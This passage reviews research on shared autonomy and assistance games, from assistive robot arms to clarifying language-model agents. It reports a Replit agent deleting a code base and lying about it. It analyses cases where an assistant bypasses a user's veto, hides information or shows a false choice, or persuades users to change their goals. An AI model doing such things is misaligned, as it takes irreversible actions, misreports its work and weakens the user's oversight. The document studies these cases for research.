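A robot with a correct list of goals can still infer the wrong one if it misreads the person's actions. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use the example of someone who may or may not be allowed to walk on the grass. If it is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely, and the person walks on the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third. A pragmatic robot, which expects a perfect teacher, lowers it to zero, which is too strong an inference if the person was just walking.

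Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is worse than taking a teacher literally. For any game in which both sides get the same payoff,

pedagogic person, pragmatic robot ≥ pedagogic person, literal robot ≥ literal person, literal robot ≥ literal person, pragmatic robot

The proof uses only the definitions. Each robot is the best response to the person it expects, so the other robot can't do better with that person. The pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal person does, because teaching is meant to improve on acting literally.

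The ranking was tested on recordings from an earlier experiment on teaching, with 60 people recruited online. Each person moved through a grid with tiles in three colors, and each color was either safe or carried a penalty. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. The robot had to work out which of eight combinations of safe and dangerous colors was correct.

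As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, though this difference was not significant. One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. In simulations in which people followed that model 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%. People must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

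Giving the pragmatic robot a better model of the participants did not make it more accurate. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an example that is easy to adapt to the two cups. Suppose a program has a record of nine pushes, each labeled with the person's goal. The people who wanted L made two pushes left and one forward. The people who wanted R made two pushes forward and four right.

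| | Wants L: left, forward, right | Wants R: left, forward, right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| Model B | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |

Model A matches the recorded frequencies exactly and makes the nine pushes four times as likely as model B does. But if the program starts with equal odds for the cups, model B is better at inferring the goals. Only the three forward pushes are ambiguous. Model A gives the right answers to all three a joint probability of 1/8, and model B gives them 4/27. (Milli and Dragan print 8/81 for model B, which would reverse the result, but their own table gives 4/27.)

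The example depends on a wrong prior, since six of the nine pushes came from people who wanted R. With a prior of 2/3 for R, model A gets 4/27 and model B only 16/125. A more accurate model of people can therefore make a robot's guesses worse if the old model's inaccuracy was compensating for an error elsewhere in the program.

Lazarski and Fisac prefer pragmatic robots for a different reason. They argue that even if a pragmatic robot's model of people is inaccurate, its behavior responds more to what they do, which gives them more control over the outcome. Milli and Dragan measured how often a robot guesses right from a recorded route, which doesn't show whether someone who notices a wrong guess can change it. The better choice may depend on whether users can learn how the robot interprets them. A person who uses the same robot arm every day could learn its conventions, while a first-time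 visitor would probably act literally.

This overconfidence also affects the other behaviors. If there is a third cup straight ahead and a literal user pushes forward once, a pragmatic robot stops hedging too early and does not ask which cup the user wants.

Designers can also look for such failures before anyone uses the robot. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios in Shared Autonomy*, had a program search for object positions and simulated joystick inputs that make an assistive arm perform badly. The program kept the worst case it found for each type of scenario, so that it wouldn't return many versions of one failure. They applied it to hindsight optimization and to policy blending. Some of the failures confirmed weaknesses theory had predicted, and others were surprising. The search worked better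 than random sampling, but it can only find failures that its simulated users can produce.

Another approach is to update the model during use. Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, prepare five models of a person, each reasoning about the robot to a different depth. At the shallowest level, the person expects no help. At each higher level, the person responds to a robot that responds to the person one level below. The program predicts how the system would move under each model, compares this with what happened, and gives more weight to the models with smaller errors. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all five models, in effect hedging over kinds of person instead of goals.

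They tested the method on simulated people who had to work with the robot to bring a system to rest. For one simulated person, the divergence between the true and estimated mixtures of models fell from 0.471 to 0.002 within eight seconds. The running cost was 40.1% lower than when the robot responded only to the most probable model, and 27.5% lower than when it averaged prepared responses to all five models.

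| Robot's response | Robot's effort | Person's effort | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to all five models | 25.8 | 67.6 | 112.4 |
| Response to the likeliest model | 182.0 | 64.9 | 187.6 |
| Average of the prepared responses | 122.0 | 62.5 | 155.1 |

Total effort fell because the robot worked less, while the person worked slightly harder. That could be the wrong trade-off for someone with little arm strength. The simulated people were mixtures of the same five models that the program used, and Ascencio Trejo and colleagues note that the program can't identify behavior outside those models. The program is also given the task at the start, so it learns how people reason but not what they want.

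### When the person changes

All of these models allow the robot to be wrong about the person, but most assume that the person stays the same. People adapt to the robot's help, as some users in the grasping study did. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) models this adaptation. The robot may know a better way to do the task than the one the user prefers, but it doesn't know how adaptable the user is, meaning how likely they are to adopt its strategy after seeing it. If the user adapts, the robot guides them to the better strategy, but if they resist, it gives way to keep their trust.

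The two-cup example shows the trade-off. Suppose the user is steering for L, but cup R would save them 6 because L is hard to grasp. If the robot turns right and the user goes along with it with probability a, they save 6. Otherwise the detour has a cost of 4. Turning right is better on average when

6a > 4(1 − a), which means a > 0.4

The robot can also learn a by turning right and watching the response, so insisting is itself a way to gather information.

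In an experiment, teams did better with this robot than with one that always followed the user's preference, and users still trusted it highly. However, the approach assumes that the robot can tell which strategy is better for the user. If the user prefers cup L, perhaps because it is theirs, but gives way, the robot may take this as evidence that it was right. A program that only counts inputs can't tell whether a user has changed their mind or given up.

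People may also lose skills, or fail to develop them, when a robot helps. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Thirty drove laps of a racetrack and thirty parked between two cars. In each task, ten people practiced alone, ten with ordinary policy blending that gave the program 80% of the control, and ten with a new method. Everyone drove unassisted before and after practice.

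The new method estimates how much a driver could learn in each situation by comparing their expected results with and without help. The difference is small when a situation is too easy or too hard. The program steers drivers toward situations where the difference is large, such as a tight turn at high speed, and is designed to give them more control there.

On the racetrack, unassisted lap times improved about five times as much with the new method as with blending. People who practiced alone improved even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice, and their driving became less smooth than that of people who used the new method. In parking, the new method's advantage was clearest when drivers started from an angle they had not practiced, where they improved more than seven times as much as with blending. Blending led to the fewest collisions during parking practice.

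The paper is about skill loss, but its experiments measured smaller gains after about an hour, not a decline in existing skills. The ratios are also imprecise because each group had ten people. Srivastava and colleagues say that longer studies should test whether the gains last.

Lower skill can also give the robot less reason to defer to the user. If practice with too much help raises the error rate of the user's veto from one in ten to one in five, the robot at the fork does better on average by acting alone after two left pushes instead of three. The user then gets less practice at supervising it, so their error rate may rise further. A robot that calculates the value of a veto only for the current trip ignores this effect.

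### Helping without inferring the goal

A robot that doesn't infer goals can avoid some of these assumptions. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) trained an assistant by trial and error, using only the task reward as feedback. It has no list of goals and no model of how people steer. It estimates the value of each possible action from the situation and the user's input, discards the actions whose value is too low, and takes the remaining one closest to what the user did. They tested it with 12 people playing a spacecraft-landing video game and, in a pilot study, with 4 people flying a real quadrotor.

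During training, the assistant still needs a reward signal that reflects the user's private goal. This is easy to provide when an experimenter assigns the goal but difficult at home. The assistant also has no explicit belief about the goal to show the user or to base a question on. When Srivastava and colleagues tried this method with simulated learners in the same game, the learners performed about as well with assistance as they did under the researchers' own method, but they did worse once the assistance was removed.

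The assistant can instead try to keep as many outcomes as possible within the person's reach. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, Du and colleagues (2020) train an assistant to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can influence what happens next. They found that this can work better than goal inference when the goal is ambiguous or missing from the assistant's list of possible goals. Because exact empowerment is hard to compute, they used a simpler substitute in a user study of a simulated teleoperation task.

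Suppose the user in the two-cup example can also move the gripper, and the robot counts how many cups they could reach within two steps:

| Position | Cups within two steps |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 |
| Fork | 2 |
| One step left of the fork | 1 |

A robot that maximizes this number moves to the fork, as a hedging robot would, without estimating which cup the user wants. It then stays there even after the user has made clear that they want L, because each step toward L would put R out of reach. The user has to do the last part alone, which can be the hardest for someone with a weak grip.

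Counting cups is also a simplification, since an assistant without a list of goals has to consider positions in general and may preserve options that nobody needs. Some tasks, such as pouring a drink or sealing a container, remove options by design. However, such a robot has a reason to leave a stop button alone, since disabling it would reduce what the person can bring about.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) made empowerment practical in larger environments. The assistant learns a representation of which future states tend to follow from which actions, and uses it to estimate how much influence the person has. The method did better than earlier ones in synthetic tests and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. But cooks usually want to make a particular dish, and someone making soup gains little from a partner who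 keeps the salad ingredients equally close.

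## Whether the evidence carries over to more capable assistants

In most of the experiments so far, people steered an arm, a cursor or a car toward one of a few targets. General assistants, such as language models that answer questions or write software, receive much vaguer requests and can do far more than move a hand. The argument that the findings carry over to them has three premises:

- An assistive arm and a general assistant face the same formal problem, which is to help someone whose goal they don't know.
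- Hedging, deference and well-timed questions follow from the form of this problem, not from anything peculiar to arms.
- The conditions under which these behaviors worked with arms also hold for general assistants, or the behaviors don't depend on them.

### A conversation as an assistance game

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, write a conversation with a language model as an assistance game. The state consists of the outside world and the messages so far. Each side can send a message or act on the world, for example by editing a file. The hidden parameter θ is the user's intent, described in words, and the shared reward is

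R = G(s, θ) − C(a_user, a_assistant)

G measures how well the final state serves the intent. C measures the burden each step puts on the user, such as the effort of reading a question or typing an answer. To solve the game, they fix a model of how the user replies, which turns it into a hidden-goal problem like the one Javdani and colleagues set up for the arm.

The formal problem is therefore the same, but this is only weak support for carrying the evidence over, because almost any request for help fits that form. The hard part is mostly specifying the possible intents and the probability of each message under each intent. For a robot arm, a designer can list the objects on the table and write a cost function based on distance. Nobody can list everything a person might mean by a sentence, and the probability a language model gives a text often changes with typos or length. REVOIR, a program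 by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, instead has a language model propose a few intents (five in one experiment) and score how well each fits the conversation. If the true intent is not among them, the program's belief is wrong until a later message prompts a better proposal.

An assistant can also be uncertain about a person's goal without accounting for that uncertainty when it acts. The arm minimized expected cost over its belief because Javdani and colleagues programmed it to. Laidlaw and colleagues argue in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF rewards highly rated single responses and so discourages a model from asking clarifying questions or hedging.

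### A house that only the user can see

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether an assistant can learn to help when it doesn't know which of a huge number of possible goals the person has. In the video game Minecraft, a person and an assistant share a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each empty or filled with one of nine kinds of block. Both can move, place blocks and break them. The person sees a blueprint of the house they have to build, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for any program to keep a separate probability for each.

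Both players earn 1 whenever either of them places or breaks a block correctly, and lose 1 for each mistake. If a block has probability p of being right, placing it has an expected reward of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

If we ignore later moves, the block is worth placing when p is above one half. Digging the foundation requires very little knowledge of the house, like the forward steps to the fork in the two-cup example, but adding the final decorations requires a lot.

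PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error from the reward alone, failed. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Some adjustments raised its contribution to 7% of the house. One of them rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from building.

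Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by simulating many possible continuations. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four things:

- probabilities for the assistant's next action
- an estimate of the future reward
- probabilities for the person's next action
- for every position, the probability of each kind of block in the finished house

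The program then simulates sequences of moves, samples the person's replies from its predictions, and scores each block by its predicted probability of being right. The network learns from the results. The program uses probabilities for each position instead of a belief over whole houses. These are enough to score one block because its reward depends only on that position.

The table shows averages over 1,000 houses that the assistants had not seen in training, with a simulated person who imitated recorded players.

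| Assistant | Share of the house finished | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero contributed nothing without a memory of earlier moves, so its help came from using what the person had already done, as the arm's help does.

The near-rational user model did not work well here. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people. The two trained only to maximize the reward predicted real players' actions badly, and they finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real players. Assistants trained with them did worst when paired with other simulated people. Models that imitated recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best model overall combined imitation with planning and needed only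 18 recorded sessions with five players.

In a user study, sixteen people then built the same house five times each. The first time was practice. The other four, in random order, were alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with a program trained to imitate an expert helper. Language models go through a similar imitation stage early in their training. The participants did not know who or what was helping them.

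| Helper | Average rating for helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Imitation program | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

People used significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. They were impressed that it broke several other wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

Nobody programmed this response to corrections, which supports the claim that such behavior follows from the form of the problem. But the imitation program and PPO faced the same problem and hardly helped. The behavior seems to come from solving the problem reasonably well, so a capable model that faces the problem without solving it well may behave quite differently.

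The study still resembles the arm experiments. The experimenters assigned the goal, both sides could see every block, and the person kept building throughout, which gave the assistant steady evidence. The simulated person used in training followed a fixed policy, and the assistant could not ask questions. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained on human ratings, partly because it's hard to judge how useful a single move is.

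They also sketch how to train a language model in the same way. Messages would be the actions, one model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task is done. REVOIR also uses simulated users, but it reasons about the user's intent during the conversation and needs no training.

### Ask, cover both readings, or guess

When a request is ambiguous, current language assistants often guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information, and could use a tool to ask the user questions.

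| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | |

All three models now have successors. A late question isn't necessarily a mistake, since an assistant may be right to wait until the answer matters, and some gaps don't need a question. But a model that asks nothing in 100 such sessions is probably not considering how useful an answer would be.

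Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, likewise found that models often commit to one reading of an unclear query and give a confidently wrong answer. Telling the models to ask for clarification was not enough, because they then either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

More reasoning doesn't fix this either. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the low setting, it asked for very few clarifications, and its answers did not consistently improve. They conclude that the model uses the extra effort to compose a better answer rather than to decide whether to ask.

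Explicitly calculating the value of a question works better. REVOIR, which does this, was tested in a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With users unlike any it had seen, REVOIR satisfied 56% of these preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than a program that always asked.

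In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, methods that asked in order to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Similarly, in the two-cup example, a second push makes the robot more certain without changing what it does. When users could correct an answer afterward, REVOIR with a smaller model needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. A robot can likewise start a turn at even odds because the user can stop it.

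Training also helps models ask clarifying questions. In *CLEAT* (2026), a trained model asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions in a test set, and correctly judged whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, clear and vague. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to clarify software tasks matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

Hedging can be easier in text than with a robot arm, because an answer can cover two interpretations and let the user pick the relevant part, while an arm can't reach for two cups at once. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes how to train an assistant to choose among asking, answering and giving several answers at once. Giving several answers works only when the output is something to read. An agent that has to send an email or delete a file must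 choose between interpretations, as the arm must choose between cups.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids guessing the person's goal by training an assistant to write only text that is predictable enough and leave the rest to the person. When someone is writing code, the assistant fills in boilerplate and stops at the design decisions, much like a robot that drives to a fork in the path and waits for the person to choose.

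Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, whose flaws can shape what an assistant learns. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user was so cooperative that it answered vague questions with the next part of its hidden goal. The assistant soon learned to repeat a generic request for more information, and the researchers had to make the simulated user stricter. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against human annotators, who agreed with it on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. They call testing with real users an important next step.

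### Conditions that an arm provides

Assistants for robot arms worked under conditions that general assistants often lack. The table distinguishes a conversation, in which the user reads each reply, from an agent that works alone for hours after a short request.

| Condition | Assistive arm | Conversation | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of goals | Usually | No | No |
| Constant input from the user | While they steer | One message at a time | Very little |
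| Consequences both sides can see | Mostly | Partly | Often not |
| A user who can stop the machine | Yes | Yes, before using the answer | Only if they notice in time |
| No influence on what the user wants | Roughly | No | No |

The short list of possible goals seems the least necessary. AssistanceZero worked without one, although its goals were all houses and so were similar. An assistant that has to come up with possible goals from scratch has a harder task. In *MindZero* (2026), a simulated helper does this while a simulated person assembles colored blocks. If the helper settles on a goal too late, it can't help much, and if it settles too early, it may help with the wrong one and have to change course.

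The user's constant input matters more. Hindsight optimization never asks the user about their goal, and it worked for the robot arm because the user kept steering. An agent working alone gets almost none of this input, so the arm's most successful method is a poor model for such an agent.

Answers also take longer when the user is away. If the answer at the fork takes ten steps instead of one, the total cost of asking rises from 3.2 to 12.2, so turning at random is better, with a cost of 4. With the hot soup, a random turn costs 53, so the robot should still wait for the answer. An agent should therefore ask about irreversible choices before its user leaves, and start with the work common to every reading of the request.

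The office tasks above took at most 49 actions, so they were short compared with tasks that take hours. *LHAW* (2026) provides a method for studying longer tasks by removing information from the instructions, then measuring how much performance drops and how much of that drop each question recovers.

### An agent that wiped a code base

*Business Insider* reported in 2025 that an AI agent from Replit, which sells coding tools, had wiped a company's code base during a test run and lied about it. Replit's chief executive apologized. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite the case to illustrate the danger that an agent will misinterpret a request and do something irreversible.

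An agent that was uncertain about what the owner wanted, and minimized expected cost, would have had a strong reason to ask first. Suppose the deletion is worth 1 if the owner wants it and −1,000 if not, and a question costs 0.2. If q is the probability that the owner doesn't want it, then

- deleting at once is worth (1 − q) − 1,000q
- asking first is worth (1 − q) − 0.2

Asking is better whenever q is above 0.0002. Even an agent that was 99.9% sure would ask.

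But this protects the owner only if the agent is uncertain about the right thing. If its model of the owner rules out that they want to keep the code, q is zero and it never asks. If it mistakes the live code for a disposable copy, it is wrong about the code, though it may be right that the owner doesn't care about copies. And most language models do not choose actions by calculating the owner's expected loss, so even a correct estimate of q might not affect what they do.

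An observer can't easily tell which of these explains a particular deletion. A system that blocks deletions until the owner confirms them works in every case, provided the agent can't get around it. It serves the same purpose as the separately verified shutdown module that Carey prefers to relying on the robot's uncertainty.

The false report is a separate problem because the owner of a code base may depend on the agent to find out what it did, whereas a user who stops a robot arm can see where the hand is going.

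### When each side sees something different

In the basic off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person is rational and knows everything relevant about the proposed action, so the robot never loses by waiting for their decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that the robot can lose by waiting when each side knows something the other doesn't.

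In their example, an assistant has to delete some files with code that another program has written. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, made for 1.0, or modern code, made for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs for running the code are:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
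| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running it is worth 0. If the assistant always waits for approval, a user with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses. A user with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and approves. The average payoff is 1.

The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and wait only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields 1 on average. Modern code yields 0 with version 1.0, because the user refuses, and 5 with version 2.0. The overall average is

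(1 + 2.5) / 2 = 1.75

So an assistant that shares the user's aims does better by bypassing a perfectly rational user's veto half the time.

The assistant could solve this by telling the user the type of code in one sentence. The user could then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. But the user could instead tell the assistant which version the computer runs. The assistant could then decide alone and also average 2. Better communication therefore doesn't necessarily lead to more deference.

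Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant loses nothing by always deferring if the user knows everything the assistant knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. Between these extremes, giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can make the best assistant defer less often. Limited communication can have the same effect. Their results assume a single round and a veto that takes no effort.

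An assistant may also have reason to limit what the user sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which the assistant chooses an action that gives the user less information than another action with the same effects. Suppose a user wants to install one of ten versions of a software package, of which only five work with their other software. The assistant knows which five, but can communicate only by hiding entries from the list. With the full list, a user who picks at random succeeds half the time. If the assistant hides the five incompatible versions, the user always succeeds.

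Hiding entries removes information from the list, but a user who knows the assistant's policy learns from the shorter list which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies never interferes when interference is judged by the whole policy in this way. If the assistant can tell the user what it knows, it doesn't need to hide anything.

They find two other reasons for interference. One is that the assistant may show a false choice to learn what the user prefers. In their example, a user chooses between two computers that both rely on ordinary processors, and the assistant displays one as having a graphics processor to find out which type the user would choose. The assistant doesn't need to do this if the user can state the preference.

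The third reason is that people make mistakes. A user has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so that setting is worth 4 on average. A near-rational user with β = 1 picks it

- 98.2% of the time with the summary, for an average of 3.93
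- 73.1% of the time with the manual if it is worth 1, and 99.9% if it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86

The summary is slightly better because the near-rational formula assumes that people choose more carelessly when less is at stake. A perfect chooser would get 4 either way. The difference is small and depends on the formula, but language models routinely summarize, whereas the robot arms in these experiments rarely had anything to withhold. Such cases also make oversight harder, because an assistant that withholds something from a user may be doing so for the user's benefit or to hide a mistake.

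### Assistants that can change what people want

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) slightly relax the assumption that θ never changes. A person and an assistant play many rounds, and the person's preference may differ from round to round. The two learn separately, and the assistant sees the reward after each round. The pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The researchers prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

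This guarantee holds only if the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits to learning when preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Someone who talks with an assistant every day is closer to the second case.

Influence also makes it unclear what the assistant should maximize. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, cup R is two steps farther away than cup L, and the robot can lose 0.5 points to persuade a user who wants R to take L instead. Persuasion gains the robot 1.5 points if the designer scores it by what the user wants at the end, and nothing if the designer scores it by what the user wanted at the start. But scoring by the initial goal would also make the robot ignore a user who had a good reason to change their mind. This choice rarely arose in the arm studies because the experimenter usually assigned the goal.

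### Several principals

An assistant may also have to serve several people who want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the game is not fully cooperative in this case, because each person gains by pulling the assistant toward their own preference. Suppose two people each show a robot where to put a pot on a table, and the robot uses the average of the two positions. One wants the pot 40 centimeters from the edge and the other wants it at 60, so honest demonstrations put it at 50. If the second person shows 80 instead, the pot ends up at 60, where that person wants it.

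Fickinger and colleagues adapt a theorem from voting theory to show how hard this is to prevent. When people care mainly about what the robot does later, not about the demonstration itself, and the robot doesn't choose at random, the only rules that give everyone a best strategy regardless of what others do are those that allow only two outcomes and those that let a single person decide.

They also consider a robot that several people teleoperate in turn, where each person's demonstration has real consequences for that person. Exaggerating then hurts the person who does it, so people have less reason to mislead the robot. Exaggerating in a message to a language model usually has no such consequences, so people have less reason to avoid it than when they steer a robot arm.

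### What an arm can test

The best argument for using robot arms as a testbed is that real people operate them, with goals the experimenter can check. A simulated user can be too helpful, as the vague questions showed, and it can't feel a loss of control. That feeling led some participants to dislike the hedging arm even though it was faster, a reaction the model's formulas would not have predicted. Arms also expose reasoning errors that any assistant could make. A robot can count its own movements as the user's, and a coding agent could likewise treat its own earlier edits as evidence of what the user wants.

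However, a robot arm can't exhibit the behaviors that cause the most concern in more capable assistants. It can't give a false account of what it has done, and it usually has little private information, so an arm that never hides anything is no evidence that a language model won't. Researchers also assume that the arm is trying to minimize the user's costs, because someone wrote those costs into its program. Whether training has given a language model anything like that aim is an open question.

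A robot arm's failures may be better evidence about more capable assistants than its successes. A method that fails with three objects and a user who is watching will probably also fail with more goals and less supervision. But some failures don't carry over. Exact planning was infeasible for all but tiny assistance games, and AssistanceZero avoided this problem by learning to predict instead. Similarly, a user who can't express a goal through a joystick may be able to state it in a sentence.

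Researchers could also build some of the missing conditions into an arm experiment. The participant could choose their own goal and steer for only the first second. The robot could have a camera view that the participant lacks and decide whether to describe what it sees. This would show how real people respond to an assistant that has more information than they do, and the experimenter could still check every claim the robot made.
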